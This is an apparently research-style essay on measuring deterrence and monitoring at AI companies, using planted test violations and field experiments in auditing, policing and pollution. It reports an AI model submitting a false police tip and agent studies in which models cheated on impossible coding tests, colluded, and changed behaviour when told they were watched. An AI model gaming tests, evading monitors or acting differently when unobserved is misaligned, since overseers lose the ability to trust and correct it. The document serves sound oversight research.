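Reviewing alerts in stages saves money and reduces the prevalence effect. Suppose models take a million actions a day and ten of them are real violations. A cheap detector catches 90 per cent of the violations and flags one harmless action in a thousand. An automated investigator then discards 99 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones.

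| What a person would have to review | Real violations | Harmless actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Alerts from the detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Alerts that survive automated review | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

Someone who read every alert from the detector would be in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers when they missed 30 per cent of the tools. After automated review, nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but the automated investigator also discards about one real violation every two days before anyone sees it. The company will learn about those losses only if it plants violations and counts how many the investigator discards.

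### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

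Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026), or on 8 October according to Landymore. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

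Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. It calls the real-world impact of the cases found so far "minimal" and much less severe than that of the cybersecurity incidents the company reported earlier. That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, but it was the police website's spam filter that limited the impact, and Anthropic's own safeguards had no effect on the outcome.

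Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was sent, and police were notified nine days later, so faster reporting could have saved nine days at most. An evaluator would need the alert logs to learn which link of the deterrence chain failed in July, because a monitor may have missed the submission or raised an alert that nobody passed on. The new classifier might not catch a repeat either. It looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and filling in a form on a website the model was told to visit may count as neither.

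The cybersecurity incidents also took a long time to surface. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter complains that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents.

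### Planting a case and following it

Before planting a case, the evaluator should write down what it contains, how far it should be escalated, the right decision and how soon somebody should make it. Dummy targets keep the case harmless. For example, an agent might fill in a form on a copy of a police website, open a file of fake passwords or try to contact a server that the evaluator controls.

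A real model should carry out the planted action, because OpenAI's first detectors read a model's internal activity, which a scripted transcript lacks. Putting a transcript into the review queue would be easier, but it would repeat the mistake at Texas City, where technicians tested an alarm by pushing up its float with a rod. Some models can recognise a test, but this test only requires the model to perform the action, which a tester can instruct it to do.

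Staff should know that the company plants cases, but not when they will arrive or which cases are planted. A coordinator outside the response teams keeps a list of the planted cases and can quickly tell senior staff whether an alert comes from one. The evaluator should choose the times at random and include nights, weekends and the busy days before a release.

The evaluator should follow each case until someone decides whether to stop the activity. Because the responders believe the case may be real, their decision is better evidence than one made in an announced drill. To protect real work, the coordinator can intercept a stop order just before anyone carries it out, and engineers can test the off switch separately.

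Suppose an evaluator plants 60 cases over several months and sets a deadline of one hour for each.

| Step | Cases that got this far in time | Lost at this step | Median time since the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs the planted action | 60 | n/a | 0 minutes |
| The monitor raises an alert | 57 | 3 | 2 minutes |
| Automated review passes it on | 56 | 1 | 9 minutes |
| Someone with authority to stop the activity reads it | 54 | 2 | 21 minutes |
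| That person orders a stop | 45 | 9 | 48 minutes |

The company escalated 54 of the 60 cases in time, or 90 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 95 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval by Wilson's method). Only 45 cases, or 75 per cent, ended with an order to stop (interval about 63 to 84 per cent). Nine cases failed at the decision and six at all the earlier steps together, so buying a better monitor would be a poor use of money. The evaluator should ask whether the decision-makers in those nine cases judged the activity harmless or were still discussing it when the hour ran out.

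The times in the last column exclude lost cases. A company could improve its median by dropping difficult alerts, so the share of all planted cases that meet the deadline is a better measure of speed.

A team that stopped everything would get a perfect score, so the evaluator should add decoys that look alarming but are innocent, such as an engineer's approved copy of a large file. If the team also stops eight of 20 decoys, its managers will soon be under pressure to ignore alerts.

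Small samples don't support fine comparisons. If the company escalated 29 of 30 daytime cases and 25 of 30 night cases in time, the night shift would look worse. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the shifts were equally good. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. With 240 cases and the same 90 per cent success rate, the interval would narrow to about 86 to 93 per cent.

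A 75 per cent chance that the chain ends in a stop order is far above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier inspection game. However, the evaluator chose the planted cases, and an employee trying to evade the monitor would choose the action it was least likely to notice. Planted cases should therefore include some that the monitor's designers expect it to miss.

### Cases that look artificial

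Responders who recognise a planted case may take extra care with it or ignore it, and either reaction spoils the measurement. They may recognise it from clues that have little to do with the violation, such as a file named "test", an account created that morning, or an alert that always comes on a Tuesday.

The evaluator can check whether planted cases are recognisable by showing an experienced analyst 20 pairs of alerts, each with one planted case and one from real work, and asking which is planted. Guessing would produce about ten correct answers, and 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high means the planted cases need revising. The evaluator can also ask responders after each case whether they suspected a test, and compare the results for those who did and those who didn't.

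Even if people can't tell planted cases from real ones, they may read every alert more carefully because they know it might be a test. This helps while the programme lasts, but the measured success rate may not hold if the company stops planting cases.

### Alarm fatigue and the cost of stopping

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore them. *Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) reports studies in which 72 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms were false.

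Planted cases add to the responders' workload. If an on-call team gets ten genuine pages a month and the evaluator adds 30 more, any given page is probably a test, and the team will learn to treat it as one. This conflicts with the lesson from visual search, where people find targets more easily when they appear more often. Airports can use frequent fakes because a screener deals with one by pressing a button, but a page that wakes three teams takes hours of their time.

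An evaluator can get round this by planting many cases at the automated early stages and few at the later stages that take up staff time. For example, the company could run 500 cases a month through the detectors and automated investigators, and the coordinator could remove all but five before they reach on-call staff. At five a month, it would take a year to accumulate 60 cases that reach staff, and the company will probably change its software or its on-call staff during that time. The evaluator should record the dates of those changes and avoid pooling results from before and after a major one.

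Stopping real work for a test can do more harm than the test is worth. A halt might waste a day of computing or cut off customers, and even an order to halt that is intercepted can distract the engineers who were preparing to carry it out. The company can reduce the damage by planting cases in small training runs that it could lose without much harm. It should also agree beforehand on how many hours of interruption it will accept and who can call off a test. But if it never lets a planted case reach an important run, it won't learn whether staff hesitate more when the run is expensive.

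### What staff learn from simulated phishing

Repeated tests may teach staff to recognise the tests. The largest body of evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group. Over eight months they sent ten different simulated phishing emails and trained some groups but not others. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicking on a message about updating an Outlook password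 and about 31 per cent clicking on one about a change in holiday policy.

A trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm had a similar result. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect on how many people clicked on or reported the simulated phishing emails. Click rates rose from 7 per cent for the emails that were easiest to spot to 15 per cent for the hardest. An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that lessons given after a click could even make people more susceptible to phishing.

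AI monitoring is only loosely comparable, because someone reading an alert is looking for an attack, while an employee opening an email isn't. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that practice on planted cases will carry over to real ones. A team's score can also rise without the team improving. A company could raise its score from 70 to 98 per cent just by replacing its holiday-policy test emails with password ones.

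One safeguard is to hold some types of planted case in reserve. Suppose a team has practised for months on files of fake passwords and now catches 95 per cent of them, but catches only 60 per cent when first tested on cases in which a model quietly edits a log. The 60 per cent figure is the better guide to how the team will handle a new kind of violation. Once the team has seen and discussed the log cases, the evaluator needs another new type, preferably written by someone who didn't write the earlier ones.

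The study by Lain and colleagues is more encouraging about fatigue. Employees kept using the company's button for reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, often enough for the company to spot new phishing campaigns quickly. An AI developer could add a similar button to its internal tools and count how many planted cases reach the response team through employee reports after the monitor misses them.

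## Measuring deterrence by varying the threat of inspection

Planted cases show how often a company catches violations, but not how many violations people or AI agents avoid because they expect to be caught. To estimate that, an evaluator can tell some randomly chosen people, teams or agents that they face a higher risk of inspection, change nothing else, and compare their behaviour with that of the others before any inspections take place.

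As in the Gujarat experiment, random assignment makes the other group a good guide to behaviour without the higher risk of inspection. Inspectors correct some of the problems they find, so it matters when violations fall. If they fall before the inspectors come, the threat of inspection must have caused the fall.

The evaluator also needs to measure violations the same way in both groups, preferably without using the inspectors' findings, since more inspections can raise the recorded count even when violations fall.

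Varying the threat of inspection measures the effect of changing the threat from one level to another. For example, an experiment that raises the audit rate from 5 to 25 per cent can't show how many violations the 5 per cent rate was already preventing.

### Threatening letters to Danish taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used this design with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and audited none of the others. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that the chance was one in two.

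People who received a letter declared significantly more self-reported income, such as earnings from odd jobs. The letters had no detectable effect on income that employers and banks report directly to the tax authority. The previous year's audits had produced the same pattern.

The inspection game can explain this difference. Suppose the tax authority's computers catch 98 per cent of people who understate their wages, because employers have already sent in the correct figures. An audit can hardly raise that risk. But if the authority normally catches 5 per cent of people who hide cash earnings, and an audit would catch 80 per cent, a letter promising an audit makes someone who hides cash 16 times as likely to be caught.

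An AI company might see the same split. If software already checks every training job against a list of approved jobs, announcing more audits of training jobs probably won't change which jobs staff run, but it could change how carefully they fill in a safety assessment that nobody normally reads. An evaluator who averaged the two outcomes would underestimate the effect on the assessments.

### Missing money in Indonesian road projects

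Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800. In 283 villages, officials learned at a planning meeting that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The other 325 kept the usual audit risk of about 4 per cent. Every village had already settled its design and budget, so the threat could not affect either.

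Officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, so an audit in one village might have frightened officials in the next. Olken therefore assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other. He also checked whether less money went missing in villages without the threat if they were closer to a village with it, and found no sign of this.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with the amount the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so his team measured the normal loss by building four short test roads where it knew nobody had stolen anything.

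In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 per cent of the spending on the roads' main materials and labour was missing. Where an audit was certain, the share was 19.2 per cent, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the threat had no effect. One way of adjusting for differences between areas cuts the estimate to 4.8 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance. When Olken included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, the fall was about 9 points with or without that adjustment. He concludes that the threat reduced missing spending by about 8 points.

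The agency audited one village in each threatened subdistrict during construction, to show that it was serious, and audited every village there after the engineers finished measuring. Villages audited early did not differ significantly from those still waiting for an audit, which suggests that the effect came from the threat of an audit rather than from the audit itself.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or purchases made without proper bidding, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the experiment made inspection certain, but inspection seldom led to punishment. Officials mainly had to fear embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken estimates that the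 threat of an audit cut missing spending to about 6 per cent among village heads who faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors inspected accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 per cent of households overall had such work. Olken finds suggestive evidence of favouritism, including that officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, though officials may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

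He also tested a different kind of scrutiny by sending hundreds of villagers written invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending hardly changed on average.

### One threat with three results in Brazil

In May 2009 Brazil's federal audit agency drew 120 municipalities by lottery and told their mayors by letter that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. This raised their yearly audit risk from about 5 to 25 per cent. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) compared three kinds of local government work in those 30 municipalities with the same work in 90 municipalities that had faced the usual risk and that the agency audited at around the same time.

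| What the auditors measured | At the usual risk | Change at the higher risk | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 points | −25 to −5 |
| Households that health workers visit less than monthly, as the rules require | 50% | About 0 | −21 to +21 |
| Households whose welfare payment doesn't match their income | 14% | About 0 | −6 to +7 |

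Zamboni and Litschig attribute the pattern to what happens after an audit. Officials who rig purchases leave a paper trail and can go to prison, whereas health workers who miss visits can at worst lose their jobs and can dispute a patient's word. Welfare fraud was already fairly rare, perhaps because neighbours and programme staff can see how many children a family has and roughly how much it earns.

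The explanation is plausible, but the health result is too imprecise to support it strongly. The interval runs from −21 to +21 points, so the threat could have improved health visits as much as it reduced corruption in purchasing. A simpler explanation, which Zamboni and Litschig acknowledge is possible, is that the health workers never heard about the warning letter because it went only to the mayor.

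Unlike Olken, Zamboni and Litschig had to rely on what the auditors found, and officials who expected an audit might have hidden corruption better instead of reducing it. They point out that irregularities that are hard to hide, such as using a bidding procedure that unlawfully restricts competition, also fell. They can't rule out that officials instead stole from funds that the federal agency doesn't audit, or waited until the year of higher risk was over.

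Zamboni and Litschig also describe an experiment in Ghana with health clinics that hand out bed nets. Telling clinics that they would be audited, and that the programme might close if the audit found irregularities, made no difference. The clinics were already mostly following the rules, so there was little for a threat to improve.

### Audited taxpayers and the neighbours of fined firms

Tax audits also affect the people who have been through one. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) studied audits that the US tax authority, the IRS, had assigned at random. They found that the extra tax audited people paid in later years was at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. Counting only the revenue from the audit would therefore miss at least three-quarters of the total.

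Counting both, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Boning and colleagues' threefold figure covers only specific deterrence, so it leaves out people who paid more because they feared an audit but never had one.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on firms that only hear about it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest.

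Johnson notes in a 2022 presentation that OSHA would ideally have chosen at random which violators to publicise. The cutoff comes close to random choice because a firm fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA is far more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so firms had no special reason to bargain for a fine just below it. Johnson could therefore compare later inspection results at the neighbours of firms just above and just below the cutoff.

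The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that a press release about one workplace reduced violations by 73 per cent at others in the same sector within 5 kilometres, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. Serious accidents also became less common, which is reassuring because accidents don't depend on how thoroughly an inspector looks. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by up to 48 per cent.

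The raw difference at the cutoff is smaller and less certain than the headline figure. In one analysis in the appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, neighbours of firms just above the cutoff had 0.43 fewer violations than neighbours of firms just below it, against an average of 2.29, and the 95 per cent interval only just includes zero. Johnson's larger estimate adjusts for the fact that a fine above the cutoff made a press release more likely but didn't guarantee one. He calculates that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. In his 2017 draft the figure was "at least 40", so the conversion into inspections is much less certain than the finding that neighbours improved.

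Firms seem to have feared the publicity more than the fine. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers had told a former head of OSHA this. But firms improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. A regulator that publicised an AI company's violations might likewise influence other AI companies only if their employees or customers could react.

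### Asking people what risk they expect

These experiments work only if the people concerned notice the change in risk. Evaluators can check by asking them, but surveys often find only a weak link between perceived and true risk. Nagin's reviews of deterrence research, which draw on work by the criminologist Robert Apel, report that the general public knows little about the penalties people actually receive. Nagin adds that most people surveyed don't intend to commit the crimes in question, so they have no need to know the penalties. A fairer test would survey people who have a reason to find out.

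*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, another study of the Brazilian programme, notes that mayors are not perfectly informed about their chance of an audit, even though the agency chooses its targets in a public lottery. An audit can therefore change a mayor's later behaviour by changing the mayor's estimate of that chance.

A firm's knowledge of enforcement doesn't prove that enforcement changed its behavior either. Johnson's draft describes a survey of 233 American manufacturers in which firms that could recall more penalties against other companies were more likely to say they had improved their environmental performance. The penalties may have frightened these firms into improving, or firms that already cared about the environment may have paid more attention to news of penalties.

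To measure perceived risk at an AI company, an evaluator should ask the engineers who could break the rule for numerical estimates, with questions such as "Out of 100 training jobs like yours, how many will somebody audit this month?" Answers to "Do you think you would be caught?" are hard to compare with anything. Separate questions should cover the chance that an audit would find a violation and the chance that a penalty would follow. A small prize for the most accurate estimate of the number of audits gives engineers a reason to think about their answer.

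Suppose a company audits 5 per cent of jobs in some teams and 25 per cent in others, and announces both rates. Engineers in the first group estimate the chance of an audit at 12 per cent on average, and those in the second at 16. The true risks differ by 20 points, but the perceived risks differ by only 4. With the payoffs in the earlier inspection game, the threshold for deterrence was 20 per cent, so neither group would be deterred. If violations are equally common in both groups, the company should announce the rates more clearly before it concludes that audits don't deter.

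Survey questions may remind people about audits and so change their behaviour. The evaluator can avoid this by surveying people after measuring their violations.

### Early experiments with AI agents

AI agents make this kind of experiment much easier, because a researcher can run the same task many times and change one sentence in the instructions. Ghosh (2026) did this in *Truthgate* with Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model. Each coding task included a test that contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass and any pass meant the agent had cheated. A system that the agent couldn't alter recorded everything the agent did.

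| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript and check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| This session is recorded | 6 |
| A rule against writing special code to satisfy a test | 1 |

All four sentences reduced cheating by more than chance would explain, and the model did just as well on tasks it could solve honestly. But the rule, which doesn't mention monitoring, worked best. The threats may therefore have worked partly by reminding the model what the user wanted. In an experiment without a rule-only group, the whole effect would look like deterrence.

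Other notices have had little effect or backfired. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran 420 teams of three agents on similar impossible tasks and told the agents not to discuss their work. Half of the teams also read that a human auditor reviewed the team chat, and these teams broke the rule about twice as often as the others. The notice may have drawn the agents' attention to the chat, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. In the same group's earlier work, telling agents that an auditor would review their files had only weak effects on cheating.

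*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for agents that could collude in a market. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their behaviour or reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more after being told that their reasoning would be monitored.

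These studies used different models, tasks and wording, so they don't directly contradict one another. But they show that an evaluator can't assume a notice that worked in one setting will work in another.

### A proposed experiment

Most of these notices say that monitoring exists but not how likely it is. A test of deterrence should vary that probability, as the Danish letters did. An AI company could randomly assign each agent run to one of four groups.

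| Group | What the agent reads | Share of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | The task | 5% |
| Rule | The task and the rule | 5% |
| Low threat | The task, the rule, and "we audit 5 in every 100 of these runs" | 5% |
| High threat | The task, the rule, and "we audit 50 in every 100 of these runs" | 50% |

The main comparison is between the low-threat and high-threat groups. Their instructions differ only in the announced audit rate, so any difference in violations must come from that rate. Comparing the task-only group with the rule group shows the effect of the rule without a threat. Both threats should name the same consequence for a failed audit, such as rejecting the agent's work and ending its access to the system.

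A separate recording system should log every run in all four groups, and whoever scores the logs for violations shouldn't know which group a run belongs to. The scoring should finish before the audits begin. The company should then audit at the rates it announced. If it doesn't, and agents or staff can find out, they will trust later announcements less.

The company can also vary who watches. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes a design in which agents learn that the observers are university researchers, unnamed people or an automated system, or that nobody is observing them. In Ghosh's experiment, a human reviewer and an AI reviewer had about the same effect, but its 60 tasks are too few to detect a small difference.

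The log should cover violations that the audit wouldn't, since the Indonesian audits may have pushed officials towards hiring relatives. Ghosh looked for this kind of shift by giving the model a second command line and falsely describing it as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used it. With only four cheats, the true share that would move to an unrecorded channel could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

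A company can run a similar experiment on its staff by announcing different audit rates to different teams. Engineers talk across teams, so it should announce the same rate to everyone in a department or office, as Olken did with subdistricts.

### How many runs the experiment needs

If violations are rare, an experiment needs many runs to show that a threat has reduced them. Suppose that agents break the rule in 2 per cent of runs under the low threat, and the evaluator wants to know whether the high threat cuts this to 1 per cent. A common standard is 80 per cent power, which means that if the fall is real, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. The number of runs needed in each group is about

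n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

Each group therefore needs about 2,300 runs, which would produce around 46 violations under the low threat and 23 under the high one.

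| Violations under the low threat | Violations under the high threat | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

In Ghosh's results, Sonnet cheated so often that 60 tasks were enough to show a large effect. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, cheated on two of the 60 tasks without a notice and on one with it. Its cheating also fell by half, but a difference of one task could easily be luck.

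Missed violations further increase the number of runs needed. If the recording system detects only half of all violations, the recorded rates will be 1 and 0.5 per cent, and each group will need about 4,700 runs.

This many runs is affordable with AI agents. Ghosh's whole series of experiments cost $318, and the largest part cost less than 20 cents per run. At that price, the two main groups would cost under $1,000. Even with longer tasks at $5 per run, they would cost about $23,000. The evaluator should use many different tasks, because 2,300 attempts at the same few tasks provide much less information than 2,300 attempts at different ones. Giving both groups the same tasks makes the comparison more precise.

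An experiment on staff needs more observations because members of a team tend to behave alike. If each team runs 50 jobs and the correlation between jobs in the same team is 0.02, the required number nearly doubles, to about 4,600 jobs (92 teams) in each group, and only a large company has that many teams.

### Why it fails for a handful of companies

Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether the threat of an audit stops AI developers from breaking their pause commitments. There are perhaps six companies to study, and each might face four relevant decisions a year. At 24 decisions a year, collecting the 4,600 observations needed across both groups would take more than 190 years.

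Even a much larger effect wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the regulator threatens three of the six companies at random, and all three comply while the other three break their commitments. This is the strongest possible result in favour of the threat, but if the threat had no effect and those other three companies were going to break their commitments anyway, random selection would still produce this split one time in 20.

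The companies also watch each other. A developer that sees a rival threatened with an audit may expect to be next, and if one developer pauses under threat, the incentives change for those that don't. Either effect would make the difference between the groups less clear.

Regulators could still run experiments on decisions that companies make often. If five developers each had to file 20 incident reports a month, a regulator could choose at random which reports to announce for audit before the company wrote them. With 1,200 reports a year, the regulator could detect a fall in the rate of false reports from 2 to 1 per cent in about four years, or longer if one company's reports resemble each other. The results would apply to routine reports, where a false entry gains a company little. A company that reports routine incidents honestly under threat of audit might still hide a test result that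 would halt its largest training run.

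## What happens when inspection lapses or can be predicted

Inspections sometimes lapse or become predictable without anyone planning a study. For example, an inspectorate may move to another city and lose its staff, or an agency may publish the dates on which it will take measurements. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment if its cause is unrelated to how the inspected parties were behaving. Natural experiments can help when there are too few parties for a randomized experiment, since a regulator with six companies to study can't learn much by threatening three of them at random.

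The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among those who lost the safeguard with the change among similar parties who kept it. Suppose a regulator loses its inspectors in the north but not in the south. Over the next year, violations rise from 4 to 9 per 100 firms in the north and from 3 to 5 in the south. The estimated effect of losing the inspectors is

(9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3 violations per 100 firms

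This is right only if northern violations would also have risen by 2 had the inspectors stayed. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years and whether anything else happened in the north when the inspectors left. They also need a record of violations that doesn't depend on the missing inspectors.

An evaluator needs to look most closely at why inspection changed. If METR withdrew its team from Anthropic for lack of staff, an evaluator could reasonably study what the company did next. If Anthropic expelled the team after a critical report, the company might already have been taking more risks, and the expulsion could be a symptom of that.

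### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern US states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, officially for better air connections. These associations, known as thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

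Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere. All faced the same rules on capital and lending. Separate examiners, who checked the books but couldn't demand corrections, mostly kept their jobs, but examinations fell by 28 per cent and many shrank to less than a day. In the deterrence chain, the move weakened detection and removed nearly all the people who decided what to do about a problem.

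| Measure | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Riskier property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Up 15 to 21% |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without items such as goodwill and deferred losses | Down about 1 point |

Thrifts' official capital averaged only about 3.5 per cent of assets in the mid-1980s, so a typical thrift that put an extra 7 per cent of its assets into risky investments would have lost all its capital if those investments fell by half. An outsider who read only the reported capital ratios would have thought the unsupervised thrifts were becoming safer.

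In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections, and extra risk stopped building up. Inspectors and local staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent, which moves the probability from about 26 per cent (the rate outside the district) to about 31 per cent. They attribute roughly 24 extra failures to it, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These estimates are rougher than the ones for risk-taking, because they are inferred from the extra risk in this district, using the link between risky assets and failure at thrifts elsewhere. A rise of 5 points among 170 thrifts would be about nine failures, so to reach 24 they seem to have assumed that state-chartered thrifts, which the study didn't examine, responded the same way.

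Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the extra risk-taking, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Texas thrifts responded no more strongly than others in the district. Commercial banks of similar size and location, which had other supervisors, showed no change. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusions.

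Deterrence explains only part of the effect, because supervisors also told boards to correct problems and would have stopped some of the extra risk after it appeared. The extra risk also arose just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make kinds of loans that most of their managers had never handled. Losing supervisors during a quieter period might have increased risk less.

### A year without routine patrols in Kansas City

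The best-known study of removing a deterrent seems to suggest the opposite. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes a trial in 15 police patrol areas, or beats, in Kansas City, Missouri, from October 1972 to September 1973. The researchers sorted the beats into matched groups of three and gave each beat in a group a different level of patrol. Five beats lost routine patrols, and police entered them only to answer calls. Five kept the usual single car, and five got two to three times the usual patrols.

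Surveys of residents and businesses showed no significant differences in burglary, car theft, robbery, vandalism or fear of crime. The police chief concluded that routine patrols in marked cars did little to prevent crime, but he warned against inferring that cities needed fewer officers.

*Does Patrol Prevent Crime?* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1992) argues that 15 beats were too few to detect a real effect. Reported outdoor robberies rose by 300 per cent in the beats with reduced patrols, but the rise wasn't statistically significant because it amounted to less than one extra robbery a month. Nobody had independently measured how much time police spent in each beat. An earlier critic had calculated that cars answering calls made police almost as visible in the "no patrol" beats as in the ordinary ones, so a potential burglar might not have noticed any change.

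Half a century later, *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* (Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the original crime records. It dropped the beats without patrols, grouped crimes into broader categories to gain statistical power, and found signs of a modest effect from extra patrols. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies and estimated that more patrols cut crime by 6 or 9 per cent, depending on the method. Only the larger figure was statistically significant. The Kansas City result is therefore more consistent with a small effect than with no effect.

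Removing enforcement completely has had much larger effects. When Montreal's police went on strike in 1969, burglaries rose 13-fold and bank robberies 50-fold, according to figures that Sherman and Weisburd cite. People across the city knew about the strike. But strikes tend to happen in tense times, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

In Sherman and Weisburd's Minneapolis experiment, police concentrated patrols on 55 small "hot spots" and left 55 others with normal policing. Calls about crime fell by 13 per cent relative to the comparison group, and observers saw disorder 2 per cent of the time instead of 4. The reduction in calls lasted about six weeks after the police cut the extra patrols, presumably because people took time to notice. An evaluator who looked only at the first month after a safeguard lapsed could wrongly conclude that it had never deterred anyone.

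### Cleaner air on every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. It publishes the sampling calendar in advance. Counties that exceed the pollution limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal road funding, so they have a reason to keep the air clean on sampling days.

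*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around 1,193 sites where air monitors ran only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the county's average pollution in the previous month was above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

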